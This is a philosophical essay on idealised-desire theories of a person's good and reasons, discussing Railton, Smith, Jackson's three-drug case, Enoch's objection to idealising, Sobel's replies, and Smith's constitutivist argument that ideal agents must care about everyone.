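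To solve this, Shemmer supposes that the man learns only what A-plus wants him to want. A-plus must then restrict itself to desires that would be rational for him to adopt on hearing this. A-plus must also be able, at least in principle, to justify them to him or to someone he has good reason to trust.

Advice against drinking petrol passes this test, because evidence could show the man what is in the bottle, and he already wants to stay alive. Advice about ice cream may fail it. Suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and A-plus has tried vanilla and preferred it. On Shemmer's view, tasting vanilla *caused* A-plus to prefer it but did not make that preference rationally required. Vanilla also serves no goal that the man already has, so A-plus has no justification to offer him.

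Shemmer thinks this conflicts with what we ordinarily believe about well-being. He imagines being in the mood for an action film and going to see one. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him wish he were watching something subtler, and he has a terrible time. A drama would have been better for him. Yet no information available beforehand could have justified A-plus in wanting him to choose the drama, since he wanted a good action film and got one. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either this account of well-being or our intuitions about such cases.

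Shemmer seems to ask for more justification than people need. Someone whose friend has been right about the last twenty films has good evidence that the friend will be right about the next one. We rely on recommendations without verifying that one person's enjoyment feels like another's, which Shemmer doubts anyone could do. He also rejects any appeal to the man's general desire for pleasure as circular, but A-plus could appeal to a more specific desire. Most people want to avoid spending an evening wishing they were watching something else, and we can describe that desire without mentioning well-being.

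Railton can also reject Shemmer's test, since Railton's definition concerns what A-plus would want, not what A-plus could persuade A to accept. A test that excludes vanilla would presumably also exclude Sobel's pineapple, one of the cases that made ideal selves attractive. As for the rift, A-plus can want the man to try a spoonful of vanilla out of curiosity, and he will then acquire the desire in the normal way instead of having it appear from nowhere.

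### Three drugs

The squash player's problem is her temper, since she knows roughly what would happen if she walked over. Frank Jackson (2024), in *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought*, presents a case in which the only problem is ignorance. Jane is treating John for a serious but not life-threatening disease, and she can give him one of three drugs. Drug B will very probably cure him partially. Either drug A or drug C would cure him completely, and the other would kill him. Jane's evidence makes each equally likely to be the cure, and she has no time to find out more. Drug A is in fact the cure.

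Jane's ideal self has full information, so it wants her to give John drug A. But a conscientious doctor in her position would give him drug B. Jackson thinks Jane ought to give him drug B too, because it is immoral to take unjustified risks with people's lives even if no harm results.

He argues that the case raises a problem for *The Moral Problem* whichever drug Jane ought to give. If she ought to give drug B, then she ought to do something her fully informed self would not want. If she ought to give drug A, Smith has difficulty explaining why a good doctor gives drug B. On Smith's account, Jane's belief about what her fully rational self would want should move her. She doesn't know whether that self would want drug A or drug C, but she knows it would not want drug B.

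Asking for advice instead of an example does not help in Jane's case. The squash player's ideal self takes her temper into account because it changes what will happen if she walks over. Jane's ignorance does not change what drug A will do. John will recover completely if she happens to choose it, and Jane's ideal self knows that.

A footnote in Smith's article, published in the same journal issue, suggests an answer. Smith distinguishes *objective* reasons, which depend on what an act would really bring about, from *subjective* reasons, which depend on what the agent can expect. To find Jane's subjective reasons, we multiply the desirability of each possible outcome by its probability. If a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 80 and death 0, and we treat drug B's partial cure as certain, then drugs A and C each have an expected value of 50 and drug B has 80. Jane has most objective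 reason to give drug A but most subjective reason to give drug B. Her ideal self's desires determine how good the outcomes are, but the probabilities come from her own, limited point of view.

Smith allows us to use either the probabilities Jane actually has or those she would have if she responded properly to all the available evidence. If she misread her notes and became 90 per cent sure that drug A was the cure, drug A would have an expected value of 90 on her own probabilities, and she would have most subjective reason to prescribe it, even though the available evidence would still favour drug B. Using the probabilities supported by the evidence fits medical ethics better, since a careless mistake should not make a reckless prescription right.

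Jackson denies that we can settle the case by saying that Jane ought to give drug A in one sense and drug B in another. People who give different answers think that they disagree about ethics, not about how to use a word. He compares this to inventing one "ought" for deontologists and another for consequentialists, which would not end their dispute. The comparison is only partly fair, because a person could follow either the deontologist's instructions or the consequentialist's, but Jane cannot follow the instruction to give whichever drug is the cure. It is therefore reasonable to distinguish which drug would be best from what she should do given her evidence. Smith would still have to say which of these his account of moral judgement is about. If it is about what she should do given her evidence, Jane's motive is easy to explain, but he can no longer define the right act as simply the one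 that her fully informed self would want.

Jackson proposes dropping the requirement of full information. The ideal self could then recommend drug B, but it would also want the man to drink the petrol if all the available evidence suggested that the bottle contained gin. Full information also reflects something people want from advice. If a pharmacist rang Jane to say that drug A was the cure, she would not reply that drug B was still the right choice. Jackson notes that financial advisors often ought to recommend shares that are certain not to bring the best returns. But they do so because they can't tell which risky shares will do well, and a fully informed advisor could.

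We could also let the ideal self keep its information and ask it for a rule that Jane could follow in every case that looks like this one to her. If she had a hundred patients like John, guessing between drugs A and C would cure about fifty and kill about fifty, whereas drug B would partially cure nearly all of them. An ideal self that knew every result in advance would still want her to adopt the rule of giving drug B. But under this rule John misses a complete cure, and an ideal self asked only about him would still want Jane to choose drug A.

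## Why the ideal self's advice should count

Jane would trust her ideal self's advice about the three drugs because they both want John to recover and the ideal self knows which drug will cure him. But if her ideal self wanted her to give up medicine and grow orchids, which have never interested her, they would not share a goal, and she could fairly ask why its wishes should settle what is good for her.

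### Two intuitions about a person's good

According to Loeb, theories like Railton's have survived so many clever counterexamples because they seem to respect two powerful intuitions, one motivational and one epistemological. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be tied to what motivates that person. If nothing could make Jane like orchids, it is strange to insist that growing them is good for her. The epistemological intuition is that informed motives are better guides than uninformed ones. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is really a simple, non-conscious robot made by mischievous aliens, and Alfred would stop caring about it in this way if he knew. His concern motivates him, but it seems a poor guide to what he should value.

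Loeb argues that no single theory can accommodate both intuitions. The difficulty appears when we imagine Jane's ideal self becoming better informed. Suppose Jane sings in a choir on Saturdays and doesn't know that mould in the church hall is damaging her lungs. An ideal self that knew only this one additional fact would want her to sing somewhere else, and so would Jane as soon as she heard. An ideal self that had listened closely to every choir in the world might find hers dreary and want her to stay at home with recordings. Jane might agree after years of listening, but she doesn't now. An ideal self that understood all of mathematics might think singing a waste of a Saturday and want her to study geometry. It would know how much she enjoys the choir but give that little weight. The epistemological intuition implies that we have more reason to trust the ideal self as it learns more, but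 Jane's own motives explain less and less of what it wants.

Brandt's patient, who learns only what current science accepts, stays closer to the actual person but may share that science's errors. Railton's A-plus makes no such errors, but may have concerns that Jane would not recognise as hers. Railton can reply that A-plus starts from Jane's psychology, so its wishes still show how she would respond to the facts. This does connect A-plus to Jane, but only weakly. Perhaps Jane would love geometry after studying it for ten thousand years, but it is hard to see why that should count against how she spends her Saturdays now.

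This drift is not inevitable. If Jane would still love singing whatever she discovered, her ideal self satisfies both intuitions. But a theory of what is good for people also has to cover those who would stop loving something if they knew more.

### Enoch's argument against idealising

*Subjectivists* about a person's good think that things are good for people because people want them. David Enoch argues in "Why Idealize?", a 2005 article that Sobel examines in detail, that subjectivists have no good reason to consult an ideal self at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

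1. A theory that defines a person's good by idealised desires needs a rationale for using those desires instead of actual ones.
2. Improving a method normally makes sense because it helps the method track facts that do not depend on it. We charge a watch because the time does not depend on the watch.
3. If subjectivism is true, desires create the facts about a person's good, so there are no independent facts of this kind for the desires to track.
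4. Subjectivists therefore cannot use the normal rationale, and they have no other that fits their view.
5. So they must either go back to actual desires or give up the claim that desires create value.

If we went back to actual desires, drinking the bleach would count as good for the thirsty person. But Enoch thinks subjectivists have a natural reason to start from actual desires, because the ideas that attract them to subjectivism concern actual people. Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do, and Railton wanted a person's good to suit that person. Enoch suspects that nobody would have introduced an ideal self if actual desires had given the right answers.

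Enoch supports the fourth step by elimination. A subjectivist might say that idealised desires give better answers about cases. Enoch replies that we could in principle construct many theories to fit our judgements about cases, so a theory needs more than that fit in its favour. Lewis suggested that idealising matches how we already justify our choices. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the result more. Enoch answers that we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that we are discovering a value that was already there.

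A subjectivist could also admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. Enoch concedes that his argument does not refute this revisionary kind of theory. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in that spirit. He also doubts that anyone idealises desires to get answers they have already chosen. Critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed self would want, and if so, idealising would be a hopeless way to get a chosen answer.

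### Wanting an option as it really is

Sobel's main reply is that idealising does track independent facts, but these are facts about what the options would be like, not about value. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first spoonful. They can do this double-blind and without any view about which flavour should win. The precautions let the person taste each flavour as it is, and the person's own liking then determines which one wins.

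Sobel says that people who misunderstand an option in a sense want it only as they falsely imagine it. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart, but the happy marriage she longs for is one she cannot have with him. Sobel does not deny that she wants to marry him, but he argues that her desire does not respond to what the marriage would be like, so it makes sense to say that she doesn't "really" want it. If wanting a thing makes it good for someone, subjectivists have good reason to ask whether the person wants *that thing* or something they have mistaken for it.

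This is a good answer to Enoch when a person wants the wrong thing, but it works less well when the person has no desire at all. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire that misrepresents it. Sobel can say that if they tasted it, they would want pineapple as it really is. But he needs a further argument that desires people would have, but don't, can make things good for them.

The reply also limits how much idealising a subjectivist can justify. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot give people an accurate forecast. In his example, an ideal self that had tried several of a person's possible first kisses could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. The ideal self also does not need every true belief to forecast well, and Sobel notes that Lewis requires only perfectly accurate imagination. The reply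 does not support Smith's requirement of coherence either, because Ruth could know exactly what Martin's solitary lunches are like and still want him to go on having them.

Sobel mentions another, Humean rationale that might justify more. On this view, we use reason to discover what is true and false. Desires are neither, so reason has influenced them as far as it can once people form them with complete and accurate information. A self with such informed desires is more rational, so trusting its wishes is not arbitrary. But information can change desires without giving people a clearer view of their options. A keen sailor who had vividly pictured every drowning in history might never board a boat again, even on a calm lake that was as safe as before. To dismiss her new fear, we would have to say she was overreacting, which assumes a standard for how people *should* respond to facts.

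In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replies to Sobel and states the problem more generally. Philosophers who define value by people's responses rarely count all actual responses equally, but privilege some of them. Put this way, the problem also affects theories without an ideal self.

### Doing without an ideal self

Some subjectivists would rather rely on desires that people already have. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel describes, counts actual intrinsic desires. If people are disappointed when they get what they thought they wanted, that suggests they never intrinsically desired it. Perhaps the woman wanted a happy life with her sweetheart and mistakenly thought marriage would bring it. The pineapple example presents no difficulty if the person already wants pleasant tastes.

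Eden Lin, whom Zhuang cites, also sees no need to idealise in a theory of welfare. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues for a simpler form of subjectivism than Marko Jurjako's, which explains reasons through idealised agents. Dale Dorsey, by contrast, argued in a lecture that subjectivism does require us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. He added that both critics and defenders had overlooked how many roles idealising can play.

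Hubin's approach keeps a person's good close to what they care about, and it doesn't require anyone to have impossible knowledge. But it works only if there is a suitable desire in every case. People come to love a child, or philosophy, without having wanted anything beforehand that would explain why it is good for them. They may have wanted good things in their lives, but that desire already relies on the idea of a person's good, which is what the approach is meant to explain. If we count the love they will feel later, we must also count the later contentment of a man who sinks into a life he would now despise.

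Enoch asks Hubin why some actual desires should count and others not. He asks the same of Robert Noggle, who privileges the desires people identify with more strongly. Sobel notes that Smith made a similar complaint in *The Moral Problem*, where he argued that a Humean cannot explain why a desire about one's own desires should outrank whichever desire is stronger. For example, an addict may want heroin and also want not to want it, and both desires are actual.

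A subjectivist could escape Enoch's question by counting every actual desire, but Sobel argues that this would defeat the purpose. Actual desires were supposed to keep a person's good from being alien to them, yet an addict may feel alienated from the craving. People seldom feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. It would be strange, for example, for a visitor to avoid asking local people about restaurants for fear of acquiring a desire that wasn't really their own. Sobel says that butter pecan ice cream can suit him even if he doesn't want it now, because he would like it if he tried it. That would also explain why pineapple can be good for someone who has never tasted it. Neither example makes a person's good anywhere near "intolerably alienating", which is what Railton, as Sobel quotes him, wanted to avoid.

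Sobel is right that most of us don't regard our ignorance as a part of ourselves worth protecting. But the restaurant example is an easy case, because the visitor already wants a good meal and eating one won't change their values much, whereas Jane's ideal self wants her to study geometry because learning has changed what that self cares about.

Williams tried to tie the authority of information to the actual person's motives. He thought that anyone who deliberates rationally already has a general interest in being factually informed. But Jane can want to know what geometry is like without wanting to become someone who prefers it to singing. Rosati's *two-tier internalism*, which Sobel also describes, comes closer to what Jane needs. It is based on the desires people would have under conditions they themselves find authoritative, at least when sober and aware. For example, Jane might trust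 a self that had heard more choirs but not one that had spent ten thousand years on mathematics.

Sobel resists Rosati's proposal, though he thinks it does a better job of keeping a person's good from being alien to them than counting every actual desire does. One difficulty is that people can be wrong about which conditions to trust. For example, a gambler might soberly decide that knowing the odds spoils his judgement, but losing his savings would still be bad for him.

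### Defining "ideal" without assuming the answer

The easiest way to give the ideal self authority is to say that it reasons as people should, but the account then can't explain what a reason is. Jane could not ask why her ideal self's wishes matter, because it would want only what she has good reason to want. But the account would then say that Jane has a reason to do what she would want if she responded properly to her reasons, which may well be true but already relies on the idea of a reason.

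Railton avoids this circle by describing A-plus only in terms of knowledge, powers of thought and imagination, and skill in choosing means. Whether clear liquids will help Lonnie more than milk is a factual question that we can answer without deciding what he ought to want.

Smith's 1994 description of the ideal agent is only partly factual. The agent has no false beliefs, and we can usually establish that a belief is false without deciding what anyone has reason to do. But he must also be free of emotional disturbance, and it is harder to say what counts as a disturbance. Suppose grief leaves a widow with no wish to return to work she used to love. If grief disqualifies her desires because it stops her wanting what she has reason to want, the definition is circular. If we use a medical manual to identify disturbances, the description is factual, but we then need to explain why the manual's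 classification should determine what she has reason to do.

Coherence raises the same difficulty. Ruth could unify her desires by caring about people in general or only about people she is fond of. If we say that one of these sets of desires is more justifiable, we seem to rely on a view about which desires she has reason to have. Hallvard Lillehammer, another critic Sobel discusses, argues that anyone who justifies idealising by appeal to rationality relies on normative notions. Many subjectivists hoped to explain value fully in non-normative terms, and those who justify idealising this way have not done so.

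A definition of this kind can still be useful. A dictionary can define "aunt" by mentioning sisters, provided it does not define "sister" by mentioning aunts. Likewise, an account of reasons can mention rationality if we can understand rationality without already knowing what reasons people have. In his later work, Smith tries to meet this condition by deriving the standards for an ideal agent from the nature of agency.

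### Does Railton's account leave David cold?

Although Railton's account describes A-plus in factual terms, Zhuang argues that in the case of David and the music festival, the account is either circular or fails to give David's good any *normative force*, meaning that it gives him no reason to care about his own good.

Zhuang argues that the definition is circular because, if David's good depends on an unexplained desire, it depends on what David *thinks* is good for him. But wanting something is different from thinking it good. David-Plus can want David to hear music without having any view about David's good. The definition would be circular if we needed the idea of David's good to say who David-Plus is, but Railton's description does not use that idea.

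The objection about normative force is stronger, but the example gives it little support. Zhuang finds it counter-intuitive that the festival could be good for David if he has no feeling for music now. But David-Plus knows what the evening would be like for David as he is. If David would be bored throughout and gain nothing from it later, David-Plus would presumably want him to stay at home. If David would start to enjoy himself after ten minutes, his present indifference is no more an objection than Sobel's lack of desire for butter pecan.

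The example does not remove Zhuang's general worry. Railton expects people to doubt a desire when they learn that their ideal selves do not support it. If David has such doubts, the advice has some influence on him. But if he is indifferent to it, he need not be irrational on Railton's instrumental conception of rationality, because he need not be failing to take the means to anything he now wants. As Zhuang notes, Railton can also judge how rational an action is by whether it serves a person's objective interests, but David can ask why he should judge his actions by that standard.

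Railton could answer that something can be good for David without giving him a reason that would move him regardless of what he wanted. This is a reasonable answer for a theory of what is *good* for people, because vegetables can be good for a child who has no interest in them. It is less satisfactory for a theory of what people have *reason* to do, since David is asking for a reason. Zhuang concludes only that the current version of Railton's account doesn't explain the link between facts and values, and allows that further work might explain it.

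### The ideal self as evidence

Enoch's argument is not a problem for anyone who uses the ideal self only to find out what is good for a person. They can say that better information makes the ideal self better at detecting this, just as charging a watch makes it more reliable. Railton can say something similar if, as he holds in *Moral Realism*, facts about Lonnie make clear liquids good for him and Lonnie-Plus only recognises this.

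The circularity objection is also less serious. Choosing a doctor with a record of good judgement is not circular, because patients are not trying to define health, but they do need some independent way of telling which doctors have judged well. Alienation does not make the advice false either. A diagnosis can be correct even if the patient ignores it because it seems completely foreign to how they feel.

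Loeb's two intuitions are more troublesome here, because the differences between Jane and her ideal self may affect how accurate its advice is. If her ideal self wants her to study geometry, it may have noticed something about what is good for her, or it may have acquired tastes that have little to do with her. We would need other evidence about what is good for Jane to tell which.

Zhuang raises a further problem about predicting the advice. We are confident that Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to be healthy, but Zhuang thinks this is because our interests are similar to Lonnie's, not because the full-information account gives us a way to work it out. If so, we will probably predict an ideal self's wishes best for people who resemble us. A music lover is likely to guess that David-Plus would send David to the festival, even if David would hate it.

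## Smith's later argument that ideal agents must be social

To explain reasons by appeal to an ideal agent, Smith needs a standard for ideal agents that he can state without first deciding what anyone has reason to do. He now looks for it in the idea of an agent. Philosophers call this strategy *constitutivism*, because it derives reasons from what constitutes an agent. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, describes the hoped-for result as "the holy grail of moral philosophy", an argument that all of us would choose to act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances. The version he has defended since 2020 runs roughly as follows:

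1. Agents are things that can know what the world is like and realise their desires in it. They are better or worse agents depending on how well they can do this.
2. An ideal agent has both capacities to the greatest possible degree, and has them robustly.
3. What an agent can know and do now depends on what its earlier self did. An ideal agent must therefore want, for its own sake, to keep its capacities and not to interfere with its later use of them.
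4. An agent depends on other agents in the same way.
5. So an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

In Smith's later argument, the ideal self who advises a person lives among others and has social desires. *The Modal Conception of Ideal Rational Agents* claims that ideal rational agents are therefore ethically ideal, which Smith thinks Aristotle and Kant tried but failed to show.

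### A standard for agents

We can rank the members of some kinds from best to worst just by knowing what the kind is. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson calls these goodness-fixing kinds. In an example from Smith, a parasite feeds off a host at the host's expense, so a better parasite is one that does this more successfully. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis, 2016) lists toasters, tennis players and burglars among Smith's earlier examples. A good burglar is one who is good at burgling, even if we don't want more burglars.

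Smith thinks that agents are a goodness-fixing kind too. An agent is anything whose behaviour is complex enough that we need to explain it by desires and by beliefs about how to satisfy them. That includes adult humans, but also infants, kangaroos, magpies and perhaps some insects. They all have, to some degree, the two *agential capacities* of knowing the world and realising their desires in it. (Magpies don't have normative reasons, because Smith thinks that only a creature able to understand that it is open to criticism can have them.)

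Smith finds both capacities in the Humean view. Humeans criticise agents for ignorance and error, and for failing to take the means to their ends, but not for their intrinsic desires. A Humean therefore can't easily reject the standard, although other philosophers can. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism’s Misunderstood Resources*, defends several steps of the argument but doesn't argue that agents have the function of realising desires. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) maintains that constitutivism is Aristotelianism in new terminology. If so, Smith's argument raises an old dispute about whether knowing what kind of thing we are can tell us how to live.

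Suppose Vera, a botanist living on an island, wants to catalogue its mosses. Her capacity to know the world is *maximal* if she could have found out whatever there was to know, however the world had turned out. Her capacity to realise her desires is maximal if she could also have realised any other achievable desire she might have had instead. Someone who wanted only what was going to happen anyway would never be disappointed, but their capacity wouldn't be maximal, because they couldn't have realised any other desire.

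*Robustness* is the degree to which Vera would keep and exercise her capacities if conditions were somewhat different. A vase that has stood safely on a shelf for a century is still fragile, because it would have broken if someone had knocked it over. Smith asks how well the agent would do in situations that differ slightly from the ideal one, then in situations that differ a little more.

### Exposure to one's earlier self

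In May, Vera wants to finish her catalogue, but she suspects that by October she will want to leave the island. She could keep herself at work by burning her boat, which would prevent her later self from doing what she wants, or by falsifying her tide tables, which would make her later self wrongly think the crossing too dangerous. She could also ruin her eyesight through neglect. If she avoids these things only because she happens not to want to do them, her ability in October to know the truth and do what she wants depends on luck.

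A Humean could stipulate that an ideal agent's desires at different times fit together. Smith replies that in slightly different circumstances the desires would not fit together, and that the Humean could not count this as a fault. This matters because ideal agents have self-control, which gets them to do what they think they have most reason to do. If all Vera wants in May is a finished catalogue, she may have most reason to burn the boat, and self-control will only help her do it.

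Smith therefore gives the ideal agent an intrinsic desire to have its capacities in the future and a second not to interfere with its later use of them, unless that use would itself be interference. He counts the lack of either desire as a defect. If Vera lost her desire not to interfere, she would still have a reason to spare the boat, and she could act on it through self-control.

In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith calls a desire only the "most straightforward" explanation of why an agent would look after its later self. He allows elsewhere that self-control could be a reflex, and a reflex that made Vera drop the match would save her boat just as well as a desire would. But it would do nothing about the tide tables, and an ideal agent has to cope with dangers of every sort. A desire is probably better protection than any set of reflexes, though this does not prove that an ideal agent must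 have one.

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, asks why a good agent should have to preserve itself. As Lindeman reports the objection, a good missile destroys itself to achieve an aim. Unless Smith can explain why agents are different, he seems to have chosen the picture of agency that best suits his moral conclusions. Bukoski was criticising earlier versions of Smith's argument, but the objection applies to the later ones too.

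Lindeman answers that a missile's task comes to an end, and its heat-seeking equipment only needs to last until then. She adopts Kieran Setiya's distinction between activities that aim at completion, such as telling a joke, and activities that people can stop but never complete, such as spending time with friends. She argues that people can never finish realising their intrinsic desires, such as the desires to care for their families and stay healthy.

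This is a good answer for people with desires like these, but Vera's catalogue can be finished. If she wanted nothing else, she would be more like the missile. Lindeman could reply that an agent's function is to realise whatever desires it has, and that this function does not end with any particular desire. But Lindeman also says in a note that ceasing to exist is not a way of becoming worse. The reply therefore shows at most that Vera should keep her capacities in good order while she exists, and leaves open whether an ideal agent must want to go on living.

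### Exposure to other agents

Other people can do to Vera most of what her earlier self could do. They can lie to her or wreck her work. They can also decline to teach her or nurse her when she is ill. She would have few abilities if nobody had brought her up.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith considers how a Humean might try to make such an agent secure. Perhaps the other people share Vera's aims. A colleague who also wants the catalogue finished will not burn it, but he might have done so if he had wanted to sell the moss instead. Perhaps Vera dominates the others because she has the only gun on the island, but then her safety depends on nobody else finding one. Or perhaps the sea isolates her, and her safety depends on no ship changing course. Vera gets what she wants in each case, but a small change could have stopped her.

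Even complete isolation would not protect Vera from every loss of her capacities. If she lived in a universe where no other agent could easily have existed, no small change would bring a ship whose crew could interfere with her, but nobody could restore her sight if she went blind. Smith therefore needs her companions to help her as well as leave her alone.

Smith therefore makes her companions ideal agents, who want everyone to have agential capacities and want not to interfere with anyone. Vera's colleague leaves the catalogue alone because he is an ideal agent, whatever he thinks of mosses. If he lost the desire not to interfere, he would still have a reason to leave it alone and the self-control to do so. Smith claims that this makes ideal agents as invulnerable to interference as any finite being could be.

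So far the argument shows only that Vera needs companions who care about her. Smith needs a further step to show that she must care about them. The reason they protect her must be that they are ideal agents, so wanting to help and not to interfere is part of being an ideal agent. Since Vera is also an ideal agent, she must want to help her companions and not to interfere with them.

Someone might object that Vera could instead have guardians whose nature is to serve her and nobody else. Their loyalty would be no accident, and she could apparently be as selfish as she liked. But deceived or injured guardians are no use to her, so they would serve her more reliably if they looked after one another, and more reliably still if Vera wanted not to interfere with them. Concern for her protectors therefore makes Vera more secure, but this gives her no reason to care about anyone she does not depend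 on.

Smith argues that his conception of an ideal agent is as economical as the Humean one, since both appeal only to natural facts, and that it makes ideal agents more robust. He leaves the argument that his conception is the best possible one for "another day".

### Concern for everyone

Smith concludes that ideal agents care about every agent. Davis quotes an earlier paper in which Smith says it would be arbitrary for agents to distinguish between their reliance on themselves and their reliance on others. Everyone they rely on has the same interest in avoiding interference, and consistency requires treating like cases alike. According to Lindeman, Bukoski objects that this assumes Vera's relationship to other people is relevantly similar to her relationship to her future self. One obvious difference is that she and her future self are the same person. If Smith dismisses this difference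 because morality is impartial, he assumes what he set out to derive.

Lindeman replies that Smith can do without this assumption. Vera directly controls only her present use of her own capacities, but what she does now can affect her future self and other people. Since she will depend on other people later, harming them may indirectly harm her future self. She could in principle come to depend on anyone, so only concern for everyone guarantees that she will not undermine herself. Davis makes a similar point in a footnote.

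Vera is supposed to care even about a goatherd on another continent whom she will almost certainly never meet. Lindeman accepts that agents are overwhelmingly unlikely to depend on many of the people they are to care about. She answers that having what it takes to remain ideal includes having anything one might possibly need, however improbable the need. But Smith's definition of robustness requires less than this, since it covers only situations *near* the ideal one, and Vera may manage without the goatherd in all of those. If we consider every possible situation, the goatherd matters, but we must also count situations in which helping people undermines Vera. Lindeman notes that someone Vera helps might later use their capacities to hinder her, and says that Smith has to explain why helping that person does not count as undermining herself.

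Vera might also treat everyone well only as a means to keeping her own capacities. Lindeman objects that even a fully informed agent would not know the future, and so could not tell whose help she would need. But a shopkeeper who cannot tell which customers will come back can be polite to all of them without caring about any. Smith could reply that the shopkeeper's politeness, unlike real concern, may end on the day he retires. This gives Vera a good reason to prefer companions who really care about her, but it bears on her own motives only if ideal agents must all have the same concern for one another.

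The difficulty is greater with animals. Smith says that the reasons to help and not to interfere protect every agent, including infants, people with serious cognitive impairments and all sorts of non-human animals. He contrasts this with Kant's view, which he interprets as protecting only those who can themselves act on moral principles. But an ideal agent has little reason to fear a magpie or expect help from one, so dependence alone does not explain why it should care about magpies. Smith therefore seems to need his earlier claim about treating like cases alike, which is attractive but already close to a moral principle.

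### Reasons to help, not to interfere and to do as one likes

If the argument succeeds, Vera's ideal self wants her to help ensure that everyone has agential capacities and not to interfere with anyone's use of them, whatever she herself wants. She therefore has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere. Beyond that, she has reason to do whatever she likes. Smith follows Kant in treating reasons as moral if they do not depend on what a person wants, so he counts the first two reasons as moral. Vera's reason to catalogue mosses is non-moral because it depends on her interest in them.

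This gives Smith part of the convergence that he failed to establish in 1994, since all possible ideal agents want to help and not to interfere. A Dalek has a reason not to exterminate anyone, even if sparing people serves none of its desires, because extermination destroys its victims' capacities. Ruth, however, may still want Martin to eat lunch alone. She is not interfering as long as she does not drive away people who would join him, and eating alone presumably leaves his capacities intact.

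The two moral reasons also differ in form. Ideal agents want everyone to have agential capacities, a desire that does not refer specifically to themselves. But Vera's ideal self wants *Vera* not to interfere. Vera therefore has a special reason not to deceive someone, even if deceiving them would prevent two other people from deceiving each other. Smith does not treat this reason as absolute. He thinks people's reactions to "trolley" cases, in which someone can save five people at the cost of one, suggest that they recognise both reasons and sometimes give more weight to one, sometimes to the other.

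These reasons are vague. Causing someone extreme agony interferes with what they can do, and causing them the faintest pain does not, but Smith says there is no exact point between the two where interference begins. Their weights are vague too. He suggests choosing the option whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one likes most resembles the mix in a world of ideal agents. This gives little guidance. Vera, for example, might have one free evening in which she could either finish a page of her catalogue or teach a neighbour to read. The ideal world presumably contains both finished catalogues and literate neighbours, so the comparison does not obviously favour either choice.

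Smith hopes that further reflection on values such as freedom, equality and respect will make the reasons more precise. Where it doesn't, people still have to coordinate. A few friends can each commit to a particular way of weighing the reasons and tell one another what it is, but strangers need social rules. For example, a town might decide that drummers must stop at ten o'clock, although nothing about agency requires ten rather than half past ten.

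People enforce such rules by threatening sanctions. For this, Smith requires that the act already be morally wrong and that it be morally permissible for someone to punish it. It is unclear how drumming at five past ten could meet the first condition if the town needed a rule because nobody could say whether late drumming was wrong. Perhaps the rule makes late drumming wrong, because people now plan their sleep around it and a late drummer upsets their plans. Smith leaves open who has the authority to punish people for breaking such rules, and what to do when a society has the wrong ones.

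Bukoski also objects that the resulting morality departs too far from what we ordinarily believe, and Lindeman does not try to answer this objection. Davis is more optimistic because he thinks the theory can explain why people usually consider interfering worse than failing to help.

### When helping means interfering

Davis considers someone who wants to take a drug that may damage his mind. Stopping him would interfere with what he is doing now, but leaving him alone would fail to protect the capacities he will need later. An ideal agent would not choose to take such a drug, because its desire to keep its capacities would be stronger. But ideal selves must also advise people on how to treat others who are not ideal.

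Davis suggests doing whatever fits best with the other person's psychology as a whole. For example, he would know more about the world if he studied econometrics, but he does not want to, and a friend who enrolled him in a summer course without his consent would probably achieve little because he would resent it. The drug user's case is harder. Davis supposes that the user wants to study a technical subject and set a good example to his younger siblings, so the drug conflicts with much else that he cares about. But his decision to take it is also part of his psychology, and he may form other plans around it. Davis thinks this gives us some reason to respect the decision, though the user's other aims may outweigh that reason. We have more reason to respect someone's choice of an unsuitable career if they have formed many other desires and plans around it, such as plans to train for it or to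 move to another part of the country.

Davis defends a presumption against interfering with people for the sake of their own capacities. He also defends a stronger claim, that people are always required not to interfere but only sometimes required to help. A person can avoid interfering with anyone by doing nothing, but nobody can help everybody, and trying to would leave no time for anything else.

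The presumption is plausible, but the stronger claim doesn't follow. Vera can always avoid interfering, but that doesn't mean she always should. If a man blocks a narrow jetty and a child is drowning beyond him, she can avoid pushing past him by standing still, but she ought to push. Smith's own view allows this, since the reason to help sometimes outweighs the reason not to interfere. He also has another way to keep helping from taking over people's lives. He thinks that non-moral reasons to have friends or make art can outweigh moral reasons, and that giving these things up may sometimes even be a non-moral mistake.

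### Advice from an ideal world

Vera's ideal self lives among people who never steal, but it can still want her to lock her door against thieves, because it is her advisor and not an example for her to copy. Smith says ideal agents have plans for every circumstance, including those in which their capacities are limited.

A harder problem is that the desires behind ideal agents' advice may not suit our world. Wanting to help everyone makes ideal agents secure because everyone around them wants the same, but among swindlers it may make Vera an easy victim. Similarly, keeping left is part of driving well in Britain but is bad advice in France. If the desire to help belongs to ideal agents because of what it does in their world, we can ask why it should guide anyone in ours.

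Smith can point out that the driver wants to keep left only as a means to arriving safely, whereas the ideal agent wants everyone to have agential capacities as an end in itself. The ideal agent therefore wants this in our world too, even where it does nothing for Vera's security. That explains why her ideal self gives this advice, but not why she should take it. She might prefer to consult a self whose desires suit the place where she lives.

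Smith does allow people's obligations to one another to vary with the kind of people around them. He imagines a "brutal apocalypse" in which most people care nothing for morality, have no friends or lovers, cannot control their impulses and cannot reason their way out of this condition. He suspects that the few exceptions would have far fewer moral obligations to everybody else, though still some, and could often favour one another. This makes the advice more realistic, but Smith does not derive the change from his argument about robustness, and he says he does not know how far similar considerations already justify favouring friends in the actual world.

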